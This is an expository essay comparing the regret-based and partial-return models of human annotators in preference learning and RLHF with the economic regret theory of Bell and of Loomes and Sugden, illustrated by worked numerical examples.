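# Regret in preference learning: psychological theories of regret and disappointment compared with the advantage-based model of annotators

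## What a preference label is assumed to mean

Preference learning gives a computer system an objective by asking people to compare samples of its behaviour. It grew out of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program that acts, such as a robot controller or a game player) improves by trial and error. Normally a designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing the agent does, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where people can recognise a good result but can't easily turn that judgement into a formula over a robot's sensor readings. The researchers therefore showed people pairs of short video clips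 of an agent and asked which clip was better. An algorithm then inferred a reward function that would explain their answers.

Developers of large language models use the same idea under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes four steps. People called annotators rank possible outputs of the language model. Where several annotators judged the same output, the developers combine their rankings. They then train a reward model on the rankings so that it can score any output. Finally, they adjust the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

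A preference label records only which of two behaviours an annotator chose. To infer a reward function from such labels, an algorithm has to assume something about how the annotator chose. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed that people tend to choose the behaviour with less "regret". Economists and psychologists had been using that word in theories of choice since 1982, for a painful feeling that people try to avoid.

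### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. At each step, the agent is in some state, such as a position, and takes an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state, which sometimes depends on chance. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment until the task ends. Many formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but Knox and colleagues mostly leave it out, which makes the arithmetic simpler.

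Take a corridor with a goal at one end. The state is the number of steps the agent still needs to reach the goal. It can move towards the goal or away from it, every step brings a reward of −1, and the task ends on arrival. Two quantities describe how good a position or a move is:

- V*(s), the optimal state value, is the expected return from state s if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. Four steps from the goal, V*(4) = −4.
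- Q*(s,a), the optimal action value, is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Moving towards the goal gives Q*(4, towards) = −1 + V*(3) = −4. Moving away gives Q*(4, away) = −1 + V*(5) = −6.

A wrong move therefore lowers the return by 2, 1 for the step itself and 1 for the step back. Nothing in the corridor is random, so the expected return equals the actual return. In a random environment, V* and Q* are averages over possible outcomes, and a good action can still end badly.

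### From labels to a reward function

The annotator sees two segments, which are short sequences of states and actions. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, these were clips of one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds over an average pair. They could pick either clip, call a tie, or say that they could not compare the two. The database stored each pair of segments with two numbers: (1, 0) if the annotator preferred the first, (0, 1) if they preferred the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. It left out pairs that annotators could not compare.

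Next comes the preference model, a formula for the probability that an annotator prefers one segment to another, given a reward function. Write G₁ and G₂ for the scores that the candidate reward function implies for the two segments. The standard formula is

P(first preferred) = exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G₁ − G₂)))

The probability that an annotator prefers one segment to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give each segment a 50% chance of being preferred, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring segment a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, and psychologists call it the Luce–Shepard choice rule. Machine-learning researchers often call it a Boltzmann distribution. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*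 (2026) equates it with the economists' binary logit model of choice, with segments as the alternatives. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

Fitting works by trial and correction. The algorithm starts with some guess at the reward function, computes the probability that this guess gave to each label the annotators actually chose, and changes the guess so that those labels become more probable. The penalty for one pair, with the stored numbers written μ₁ and μ₂, is

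loss = −[μ₁ log P(first preferred) + μ₂ log P(second preferred)]

Suppose the current estimate of the reward function gives an 88% probability that the annotator chooses the first segment. The loss is about 0.13 if the annotator did choose it and about 2.13 if they chose the other one. The sum over all pairs is the cross-entropy loss, and minimising it finds the reward function under which the observed labels are most likely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. To account for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, so the predicted probability never rises above 95%.

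The formula contains two easily confused assumptions. The first is that an S-curve turns a difference in scores into a probability. The second is what goes into G, the quantity the annotator compares. Knox and colleagues keep the curve and the loss and change only G. The choice of G matters because fitting can adjust only the reward function. If annotators respond to something that G leaves out, the algorithm will still fit their labels by altering the reward.

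Few people in the field take the formula as literal psychology. *From Approximation to Emergence* says the model does not make human values scalar or logistic, and treats the reward as a stand-in for whatever the annotator is using to choose. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns that preference labels are judgments people make under instructions, within a culture and often in a hurry. An annotator may pick the longer response because it looks more helpful, or prefer a wrong answer because it sounds confident. Coyne raises a separate problem, that designers rarely explain whether a label should count because it extends their own judgment to new cases, because it is evidence about some fact, or because the annotators have some authority to decide. Knowing exactly what the annotator was thinking would not settle that question.

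### Partial return

The usual choice for G is the partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the segment. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (August 2026) report in *SP3O*, a paper on learning from segments, that most of the literature still assumes it. In the best-known applications to language models, a segment is one response to one prompt, so its partial return is the reward model's score for that response.

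The assumption gives an odd answer in the corridor. Suppose one segment shows the agent moving from four steps away from the goal to two, and another shows it moving from four steps away to six. Each segment contains two steps, so each has a partial return of −2, and the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. Most people would surely pick the first. Knox and colleagues use a similar pair on a grid and suspect their readers will prefer the segment that moves toward the goal. Assmus and colleagues give a variant in which two agents have the same average distance from the goal during the clip, but one is approaching it and the other is moving away.

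Partial return omits the value of the state where a segment ends. The first segment ends in a state worth −2 and the second in a state worth −6, but neither value is included in the sum.

The omission can also make partial return favor the worse segment. Knox and colleagues describe two segments of a car moving at high speed near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading straight for the wall, but the segment ends just before an imminent bad crash. In the second, the car escapes a likely crash but scrapes the wall and receives a penalty. The first segment has the higher partial return. The problem is clearest in games such as chess and football, where the reward stays constant until the end, so all earlier segments of the same length have the same partial return.

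The instructions that Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors provide a fair defence of partial return. Contractors were asked to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to decide only on "events you actually witness in the clip." For the Atari games, they were also asked to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Someone who follows such instructions comes fairly close to adding up rewards. Most of the simulated robots also had a task like running to the right, where what happens in a second and a half is a good sample of what matters. So partial return began partly as a description of annotators and partly as a request to them. It already had some trouble in the Atari games with sparse rewards, where the researchers' synthetic annotator, a program that compared the true rewards of two clips, quite often found zero reward in both and reported a tie.

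Knox and colleagues instead score a segment by how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. Assmus and colleagues object that an annotator may not know what the best policy is. Their own model combines the rewards in the segment with a rough forecast of how the agent shown will perform afterward, which is less demanding for the annotator.

### Gambles and states of the world

Good luck also raises a segment's partial return. Knox and colleagues give the example of a lottery ticket. Buying one is usually a bad decision, but a segment in which the ticket wins has a high sum of rewards. Separating the decision from the luck requires the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, which is also where the psychological theories of regret start.

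The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a person deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The person chooses between two acts but can't control which of two states of the world occurs, rain or no rain. (A state of the world determines the outcome of every available act, unlike a state in reinforcement learning, which is the situation the agent is in when it acts.) Each combination of act and state leads to one outcome, and each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the person prefers it.

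| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave umbrella | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

Here, a gamble is a row of the table, which lists the outcome in each state. Its expected utility is the average of the utilities in the row, weighted by probability. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it is the better choice under the theory.

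The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If being dry but encumbered is worth 4, being wet 2 and being dry and free 8, the outcomes rank the same as before, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Labels that only rank outcomes would be the same for a person with these utilities and a person with the earlier ones, though the two should act differently.

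Suppose the person with the original utilities leaves the umbrella at home and it doesn't rain. This is the best outcome in the table, but leaving the umbrella was still the worse of the two decisions. An annotator could judge the walk by its outcome or by the decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do both, and that training and the design of the labelling interface influence which they do.

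Expected utility theory assigns each act a number based on the outcomes in that act's row and their probabilities, then compares the numbers. An act's number doesn't depend on what the other act would have brought in the same weather, though this may matter a good deal to a person standing in the rain without an umbrella.

### Four technical senses of "regret"

*Shortfall from optimal action.* Knox and colleagues define a segment's regret as the total amount by which its actions reduce the expected return below what the best actions would have given, whether or not anyone feels regret. The move away from the goal in the corridor therefore has a regret of 2.

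David Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982) describes regret as the sense of loss a person may feel on learning that another choice would have turned out better. Someone who anticipates this feeling may give up some money to avoid it. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a similar theory the same year.

*Cumulative loss in online learning.* In online learning, an algorithm chooses repeatedly without knowing future payoffs. Its regret is the gap between its total payoff and that of the best single action in hindsight. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) divides this gap by the number of rounds and requires the average to shrink to zero for every possible sequence of payoffs.

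Leonard Savage proposed the minimax regret rule in 1951. For each act, find the largest amount by which it could fall short of the best act in the same state of the world, then choose the act for which that amount is smallest. The rule ignores probabilities. In the umbrella table, both acts can fall short by as much as 5, so the rule ranks them equally even though rain is more likely.

Only two senses of regret matter in preference learning, the shortfall from optimal action and the anticipated emotion. Researchers have proposed both as accounts of how people choose, and both compare what happened with something better that did not. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) lists the regret model, alongside partial return, as a standard way to model labels. The two senses are also easy to confuse. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large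 Language Models* (2026) asserts that people judge behaviour against "counterfactual best outcomes", which resembles Bell's wording, and concludes in the same sentence that preferences are tied to relative suboptimality, which is the shortfall that Knox and colleagues compute. Knox and colleagues are more careful. They assume that choices follow the logistic curve, that annotators can recognise optimal behaviour, and that annotators prefer a good decision to a lucky one. None of these assumptions mentions a feeling.

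## Regret as shortfall from the best available action

Partial return ignores where a segment leaves the agent. Knox and colleagues put that information back. They begin with tasks that involve no chance, where an action in a given state always has the same result. For a step that takes the agent from state s to state s′ and brings reward r, they define

regret of one step = V*(s) − [r + V*(s′)]

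The regret of a step is V*(s), the best return available before the step, minus the sum of the reward the agent has just received and the best return still available afterwards. These two amounts are equal after an optimal action, so the regret is zero, and after any other action the regret is the return lost by taking it.

When the steps of a segment are added up, the value of every state in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. This leaves the deterministic form:

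regret = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)]

In the corridor, the clip from four steps away to six has a regret of −4 − [−2 + (−6)] = 4. The clip from four steps away to two has a regret of −4 − [−2 + (−2)] = 0. Regret with its sign reversed is the change in expected return, which is the reward in the segment plus the value of its end state minus the value of its start state.

Knox and colleagues then use the same S-curve as before, except that the lower score now wins:

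P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret₂ − regret₁)))

An annotator who follows this formula has a 98% chance of picking the clip that approaches the goal, where partial return gave 50%.

In a task without chance, the two models agree when both segments start in the same state and run until the task ends. The start values cancel and the end values are zero, so only the partial returns remain. In such tasks, partial return therefore goes wrong only when annotators see segments that stop before the task ends or compare segments that start in different states.

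### Taking out the luck

The deterministic form of regret fails when outcomes depend on chance. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a task that has a single decision. The safe action always gives a reward of 0. The risky action gives a reward of either r_win or −10, with equal probability, and the task then ends. If r_win is 11, the risky action is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0.5 on average, so it is the better choice and V*(start) = 0.5.

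If the agent chooses the risky action and loses, the segment's deterministic regret is 0.5 − [−10 + 0] = 10.5. If the agent chooses the safe action, the deterministic regret is only 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The losing segment has much higher regret even though the risky action was the right decision and the safe action was the wrong one.

To correct this, Knox and colleagues measure how much luck each step contained. A step's luck is the difference between what it actually led to and what the action was worth on average:

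luck = [r + V*(s′)] − Q*(s,a)

In the losing segment, the luck is −10 − 0.5 = −10.5. Adding it to the deterministic regret of 10.5 gives zero, as it should for an optimal action. In general, the actual outcome r + V*(s′) cancels when the two expressions are added:

V*(s) − [r + V*(s′)] + [r + V*(s′)] − Q*(s,a) = V*(s) − Q*(s,a)

The difference Q*(s,a) − V*(s) is the optimal advantage, A*(s,a), which is zero for a best action and negative for any other. Advantage regret is the negative of the sum of these advantages over the segment. If later rewards are discounted, the advantages at later steps are discounted in the same way.

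| Segment | Partial return | Deterministic regret | Luck | Advantage regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Risky, wins | 11 | −10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Risky, loses | −10 | 10.5 | −10.5 | 0 |

Luck averages out to zero over many repetitions, so the deterministic form is right about an action on average, though it can be far off for a single clip. It may still describe some annotators better than the corrected form does. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) links the deterministic form to preferences over outcomes and the corrected form to preferences over decisions. "The regret model" is therefore two models, which would score buying a winning lottery ticket differently. The human labels that Knox and colleagues collected can't show which form fits people better, because the task contained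 no chance.

### What the model asks of an annotator

The logistic curve is the least troublesome assumption. The partial-return model makes it too, and the main theoretical result for regret holds without it.

Recognising optimal behaviour is harder. Knox and colleagues compare the assumption that annotators can do it to a common one in imitation learning, where algorithms learn from human demonstrations and treat them as optimal or nearly so. They expect their assumption to hold less well when annotators have less expertise. When both segments contain mistakes, the formula also requires the annotator to judge how far each mistake falls short of the best available action.

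That judgement depends on what the annotator believes about the environment. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly. An annotator wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, and therefore prefers a clip in which the robot heads left. A learning algorithm that is given the real layout, and assumes that the annotator knows it too, can explain the label only by placing a large reward at the left edge, even though the annotator's goal is for the robot to reach the treasure.

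Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring a segment by its partial return plus the annotator's own estimate of what will follow, and fitting that estimate separately from the reward. In a simulation on a five-by-five grid, they gave two artificial annotators the same goal but different beliefs about whether the grid wraps around at its edges. Their method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons of short segments to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range, which is a large number for a grid of 25 squares. The objection still seems right, because people often label behaviour in systems they understand poorly.

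When outcomes depend on chance, the model's most demanding assumption is that annotators prefer good decisions to lucky ones. In the table above, the risky segment that loses has a regret of 0 and the safe segment has a regret of 0.5. The model therefore gives an annotator a 62% chance of preferring the segment in which the agent loses 10 to the one in which it loses nothing. Someone trained to judge decisions might well answer that way, but most people seem unlikely to do so without training.

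### Better than best, or better than usual

The idea that human feedback resembles an advantage is older than the regret model. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, proposed it for trainers who praise or scold an agent while it acts. Their learning algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats each piece of feedback as an estimate of

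A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)

Here π is the agent's current policy, its way of choosing actions, and both values assume the agent continues to follow it. The baseline is what the agent usually does, whereas Knox and colleagues use the best it could do.

Suppose three actions lead to returns of 0, 1 and 2. If the agent nearly always takes the worst action, the middle action has an advantage of about +1 and receives praise. Once the agent has learned to take the best action, the middle action has an advantage of about −1 and receives criticism. The middle action's optimal advantage is −1 throughout. Under COACH's formula, praise for a good action also fades as the action becomes a habit, since the agent is no longer doing better than usual.

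MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people behave like this by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Participants learned beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and rated every step from −50 (scolding and a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). For two rounds, the dog behaved as described. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest.

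The first step of that third round was therefore the same action in the same place for everyone. Trainers of bad dogs gave it an average rating of 9.8, trainers of alright dogs −18.3 and trainers of good dogs −10.8. The step's optimal advantage is the same in all three cases, so it can't explain why trainers of bad dogs rated it higher. The current-policy advantage can, but it fits the ratings imperfectly, because the alright dog was doing what it always did, which should have earned about zero, and its trainers gave the lowest average rating.

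The experiment concerns ratings of single actions. Comparisons partly remove the difference, because if two one-step clips start in the same state, V^π(s) is the same for both and cancels, as V*(s) does in the regret model. What the annotator expects the agent to do next still matters. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, which Knox co-wrote, replaces the optimal policy as the comparator with the policy that the annotator believes the agent will have after training. In its example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The cliff road is better for a flawless driver and much worse for a clumsy one.

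One group of people watched a video of a car driving well, and another watched a video of it crashing. Both groups then compared clips of faster and more cautious driving. With 46 people in each group, those who had seen the crashes leaned more towards caution (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third that saw no video.

A simulation on a grid with cliffs tested whether annotators should allow for an agent's random actions. When the agent acted at random half the time, labels made with this in mind led to an average return of −7.36, against −8.45 for labels made as if the agent were flawless. When it acted at random only a tenth of the time, labels made as if it were flawless did better, with an average return of 3.11 against 1.47. The researchers conclude that annotators should judge against optimal behaviour if labels are unlimited and error-free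 and the agent is capable of any policy.

### What unlimited labels would reveal

Knox and colleagues prove their main theoretical result under similar conditions. They imagine a data set in which every pair of segments of some fixed length appears infinitely often, with labels that a preference model generates from a true reward function. An algorithm that assumes the same preference model then looks for the reward function and discount factor that best fit the labels. The preference model is *identifiable* if, for any task and segment length, every best fit has the same optimal policies as the truth, even if the rewards themselves differ.

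The regret model is identifiable. The theorem covers any rule that gives the segment with less regret more than a 50% chance and splits ties evenly, including a rule with no errors at all. The proof depends on the fact that regret has a floor of zero:

1. A reward function that fits the unlimited data perfectly must reproduce every choice probability, so it ranks all segments in the same order as the true one.
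2. The segments at the top of the true ranking have zero regret, which means that they contain only optimal actions. The same holds for the top of the fitted ranking.
3. The two rankings are identical, so the same segments are optimal under both reward functions.
4. Those segments show every optimal action in every state. The optimal policies are the ones that use only these actions, so they are the same as well.

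Regret has a minimum of zero, which a segment reaches when every action in it is the best available, but partial return has no such bound. Under partial return, the segment with the most reward ranks highest, though that reward may come from luck or a good starting state.

Averaging out luck discards information. In the risky task, an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10 is worth 0.5 on average, and so is an even chance of winning 1 or losing 0. Both versions produce the same advantage regrets and therefore the same labels. If the chance of winning later falls to a tenth, the first gamble is worth −7.9 and the second 0.1, so the agent should refuse the first and accept the second. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that, when rewards may depend on the next state, no data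 that can be computed from Q-values, including advantage regret, can guarantee good behaviour after the environment's probabilities change. Identifiability in Knox and colleagues' sense applies to the task in which people gave the labels.

### Three ways for partial return to fail

If annotators in the safe-or-risky task make no errors and always choose the segment with the higher partial return, they rank winning above safety and safety above losing. They give this ranking whether the reward for winning is 11, which makes the risky action best, or 9, which makes the safe action best, so the algorithm cannot learn from any number of labels which action to take. The deterministic form of regret has the same weakness, since it also ranks the three segments in that order in both cases. Under advantage regret, annotators prefer both risky segments to the safe one when the reward is 11, and prefer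 the safe one to both when it is 9.

As in the umbrella problem, a ranking of outcomes doesn't show which gamble to take. An annotator who compares decisions is comparing gambles, so the labels show whether the possible win makes up for the possible loss.

Knox and colleagues also give an example without chance. An agent can leave a building at once for a penalty of 10, or take a two-step detour with a penalty of 4 per step. The detour is better because its total penalty is 8. At 6 per step the total would be 12, and leaving at once would be better. In both cases, an annotator who compares single steps by partial return ranks the immediate exit below any other step. Comparing longer segments would give the correct ranking in this example, but they show how to build a similar one for any fixed segment length.

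Under partial return, annotators' errors can reveal the size of a reward. If choices follow the logistic curve, an annotator comparing the winning segment with the safe one chooses wrongly about once in 60,000 times if the win is worth 11, and about once in 8,000 times if it is worth 9. With unlimited data, an algorithm could measure these rates and work out the reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that logistic choices between segments of any length determine the reward for every possible transition, but they add that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the errors. Knox and colleagues call this reliance a crutch, which seems fair. Nobody will collect enough labels to count mistakes that rare, and there is no reason to expect tired or careless annotators to make them at exactly the rate the formula requires.

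In tasks of variable length, adding a constant to every reward can change the optimal policy. Each step in the corridor brings −1, so the best policy is to reach the goal quickly. If 2 is added to every reward, each step brings +1, and the best policy is to stay away from the goal forever. When two segments have the same number of steps, the partial return model gives the same choice probabilities before and after the change, because the constant adds the same amount to both partial returns. Logistic errors therefore don't help distinguish the two reward functions. Under the regret model, the added constant changes which actions are optimal and so changes the labels.

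Knox and colleagues report encountering the problem in their own experiments, where partial return did very badly on grid tasks until they added a stopgap. They suspect that this problem partly explains why researchers often force every episode to have the same length. Comparing segments of different lengths would also reveal the constant, so their result doesn't contradict the one by Skalse and colleagues.

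*Single steps and an unknown discount factor.* Suppose an agent can take a reward of 2 now or wait one step for a reward of 3. Waiting is best with a discount factor of 0.9, which makes the later reward worth 2.7, but the agent should take the 2 if the discount factor is 0.5, since the later reward is then worth only 1.5. The partial return of a one-step segment is its immediate reward, so labels based on it are the same for both discount factors. Regret compares each action with the best achievable return, which depends on the discount factor, so the preferred action changes from waiting to taking the 2.

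This matters for language models, where segments are usually one step long, but it matters less if designers already know the discount factor, as Skalse and colleagues assume. Knox and colleagues also point to findings in psychology and economics that people generally don't discount the future at a constant rate, so there may be no single discount factor to recover with either preference model.

### Useful labels and real ones

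The identifiability theorem applies to labels generated by the preference model itself. Designers can use it to determine which kind of label would be most informative if annotators reliably supplied it, but it is not evidence that people judge by regret rather than partial return.

The same limit applies to Knox and colleagues' experiments with synthetic labels. They generated 100 deterministic grid tasks and had each preference model label the same pairs of three-step segments, then learn from its own labels. The regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often at every data set size, with or without errors in the labels. So its labels are more useful in realistic quantities too, at least on small grids. Learning from them also takes more computation, because measuring regret exactly means working out the best behaviour under every reward function the algorithm tries. Knox and colleagues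 used an approximation.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites the regret model's better identifiability as evidence that assumptions about the annotator affect how much of the reward the labels can reveal. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) concludes that if some labels are more useful than others, designers can try to get people to produce the more useful ones, as well as looking for a formula that fits what people already do.

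## Regret theory: comparing what each option would have yielded

Regret theory deals with how people feel once they know how their luck turned out, while advantage regret excludes luck. Someone who leaves an umbrella at home and gets wet ends up with a utility of 0 and knows that taking it would have yielded 5. Someone who had no umbrella would be just as wet but would have no choice to regret. In the 1982 theories of Bell and of Loomes and Sugden, people take such regret into account when they choose.

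Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* presents regret as a missing part of the description of an outcome. When economists described the outcomes of gambles by money alone, people's choices seemed to break the rules of expected utility. Bell suggested that these choices may follow the rules if people care about regret as well as money.

### From a feeling to a formula

Suppose a person has to choose between options A and B. State of the world i occurs with probability pᵢ, and in that state A yields aᵢ and B yields bᵢ. Herweg and Müller (2019), in *Regret Theory and Salience Theory*, write M(x, y) for the satisfaction of getting x when the other option would have yielded y. Choosing A is worth the probability-weighted average of M(aᵢ, bᵢ), and choosing B is worth the same average of M(bᵢ, aᵢ). The comparison therefore depends on a single function, the regret function:

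ψ(x, y) = M(x, y) − M(y, x)

The person chooses A over B when

Σ pᵢ ψ(aᵢ, bᵢ) > 0

Each term is the weight that one state contributes in favour of A. Loomes and Sugden, in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (1987), wanted ψ to have these properties:

- Skew-symmetry: ψ(x, y) = −ψ(y, x). Whatever counts for A in a state counts equally against B. This follows from the definition of ψ. It also means that ψ(x, x) = 0, so a state in which both options yield the same outcome has no influence on the choice.
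- Increasingness: ψ(x, y) rises when x rises.
- Regret aversion: if x > y > z, then ψ(x, z) > ψ(x, y) + ψ(y, z). One large gap counts for more than two smaller gaps that add up to it. Loomes and Sugden called this property convexity.

The signed square has all of these properties. It squares the difference between the two outcomes and keeps the sign, so ψ(20, 0) = 400 and ψ(0, 20) = −400. Splitting the gap of 20 into two gaps of 10 gives only ψ(20, 10) + ψ(10, 0) = 200. The worked examples below use the signed square because it makes the arithmetic easy, though it is probably much steeper than most people's ψ.

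The narrower 1982 version of the theory assumes that ψ(x, y) = f(u(x) − u(y)), where u is a utility and the function f curves upwards for positive differences. Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue (2007), in *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory*, note that the theory's founders interpreted u differently. Bell took it to measure strength of preference, while Loomes and Sugden took it to be "choiceless utility", the pleasure a person would get from an outcome they received without having any choice.

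Regret aversion does not change the choice in the umbrella problem. Taking the umbrella is better by 5 in the rain and worse by 5 in dry weather, so the signed square gives 0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 25 = 5, and the person takes it, as they would under expected utility theory. The two theories can disagree only when the size of the gap differs between states.

If ψ is linear, so that ψ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), they never disagree:

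Σ pᵢ [u(aᵢ) − u(bᵢ)] = Σ pᵢ u(aᵢ) − Σ pᵢ u(bᵢ)

The right-hand side is the expected utility of A minus the expected utility of B. Each option can now be evaluated separately, so it no longer matters which outcomes of A and B occur in the same state.

A person can feel a great deal of regret and still choose this way. Some researchers write the satisfaction of getting x and missing y as u(x) + R(u(x) − u(y)), where R is the regret or rejoicing that comes from the comparison. Bleichrodt and colleagues show that this amounts to

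f(d) = d + R(d) − R(−d)

Suppose R(d) = d, so that missing out on 10 units hurts as much as losing another 10. Then f(d) = 3d, and tripling every difference changes no choice. The theory predicts different choices from expected utility only if large differences matter out of proportion to their size. So a person whose choices fit expected utility may still feel regret.

### Lottery tickets, insurance and the common ratio

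Many people buy both lottery tickets and insurance, though the first adds risk and the second removes it. Suppose a ticket costs 2 and has a 1% chance of winning 100. It is a poor buy on average, since the chance of winning is worth only 1. A buyer who wins is 98 better off than if they had not bought it, and a buyer who loses is 2 worse off. The signed square gives

0.01 × 98² − 0.99 × 2² = 96.04 − 3.96 = 92.08

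The sum is positive, so the person buys the ticket. Now suppose the same person has a 1% chance of losing 100 and can insure against it for 2. Insurance leaves them 98 better off if the loss occurs and 2 worse off if it doesn't. These gaps and their probabilities are the same as for the ticket, so the person buys the insurance too. Both times, the person is willing to waste a small sum to avoid a small chance of a very large regret.

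Expected utility theory can explain both purchases only if the utility curve is concave in some places and convex in others. A curve that is concave throughout, so that each extra unit of money matters less than the one before, can justify the insurance but not the ticket, while one that is convex throughout can justify only the ticket. The signed square also explains both purchases, but it makes them too attractive. It implies that the person would pay up to about 9 for either one, nine times what it is worth on average.

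The common-ratio pattern is harder for expected utility theory. It goes back to Maurice Allais, a French economist who described several such violations in 1953. Consider these two choices:

- 30 for certain, or an 80% chance of 40
- a 25% chance of 30, or a 20% chance of 40

Many people take the certain 30 in the first choice and the chance of 40 in the second. Expected utility theory rules this out. If the utility of nothing is zero, preferring the certain 30 means that u(30) > 0.8 × u(40). Dividing both sides by 4 gives 0.25 × u(30) > 0.2 × u(40), so the same person should prefer the chance of 30 in the second choice.

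In regret theory, the sum for the risky option in the first choice is

0.8 × 10² − 0.2 × 30² = 80 − 180 = −100

and the person takes the certain 30. The second sum depends on how the two chances are related. If separate draws decide them, both options win with a probability of 0.05, only the risky one wins with a probability of 0.15, and only the safer one wins with a probability of 0.20. The sum for the risky option is then

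0.05 × 10² + 0.15 × 40² − 0.20 × 30² = 5 + 240 − 180 = 65

and the person switches to the chance of 40. The switch comes from the middle term. The person might end up with nothing in a state where the other option would have paid 40, and this regret was not possible in the first choice.

That explanation predicts, unusually, that a person's choice can change even when the odds of each option don't. Suppose a first draw gives the person a 25% chance of facing the original problem, and otherwise both options pay nothing. The odds of each option are the same as before, but the risky option can now win only if the safer one does. The sum is 0.20 × 10² − 0.05 × 30² = −25, a quarter of the original −100, and the person goes back to the safer option. A change in choice caused only by which outcomes fall in the same state is called a juxtaposition effect. Herweg and Müller point out that regret theory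 attributes the common-ratio pattern to such effects, while most rival theories attribute it to how people respond to probabilities. Regret theory assumes that people perceive the probabilities correctly.

### A cycle of three gambles

Juxtaposition can also make preferences run in a circle. Suppose there are three equally likely states and three gambles:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
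| A | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 10 |

With the signed square, the comparisons are:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | −100 | −100 | +400 | +67 |
| B against C | −100 | +400 | −100 | +67 |
| C against A | +400 | −100 | −100 | +67 |

The person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In each comparison, the preferred option is worse by 10 in two states and better by 20 in the third, and the single large gap outweighs the two small ones. With a linear ψ, the gaps would cancel and the person would be indifferent. If small gaps counted more than in proportion to their size, the cycle would run the other way. Regret aversion therefore predicts the direction of the cycle as well as its existence, and experimenters can test this.

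All three gambles offer a one-third chance each of 0, 10 and 20, so a theory that values an option only by its own outcomes and probabilities must give them the same value. Herweg and Müller list prospect theory and disappointment theory among such theories. Any theory that gives each option a single number rules out preference cycles, because if A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's is higher than C's. The standard preference model in machine learning also rules them out, since it gives each segment a score.

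In 1982 Peter Fishburn proposed a theory that resembles regret theory but compares probability distributions two at a time, without reference to states. It can produce cycles among gambles with different odds, but not this one, because skew-symmetry makes a person indifferent between two identical distributions. Regret theory produces this cycle only because of which outcomes share a state. If separate draws decide A and B, it also predicts indifference, because there are then nine equally likely pairs of outcomes, and each unequal pair, such as 20 against 0, is cancelled by its reverse.

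A similar cycle can explain a puzzle known as preference reversal, in which people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they turned down. Suppose a safer bet has an 80% chance of paying 40, a long shot has a 20% chance of paying 90, and separate draws decide them. With the signed square, the safer bet wins the direct comparison:

0.64 × 40² − 0.16 × 50² − 0.04 × 90² = 1,024 − 400 − 324 = 300

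But the person would swap the safer bet for any certain sum above 26.7, and the long shot only for a certain sum above 30. So they prefer the safer bet to the long shot, the long shot to a certain 28, and a certain 28 to the safer bet.

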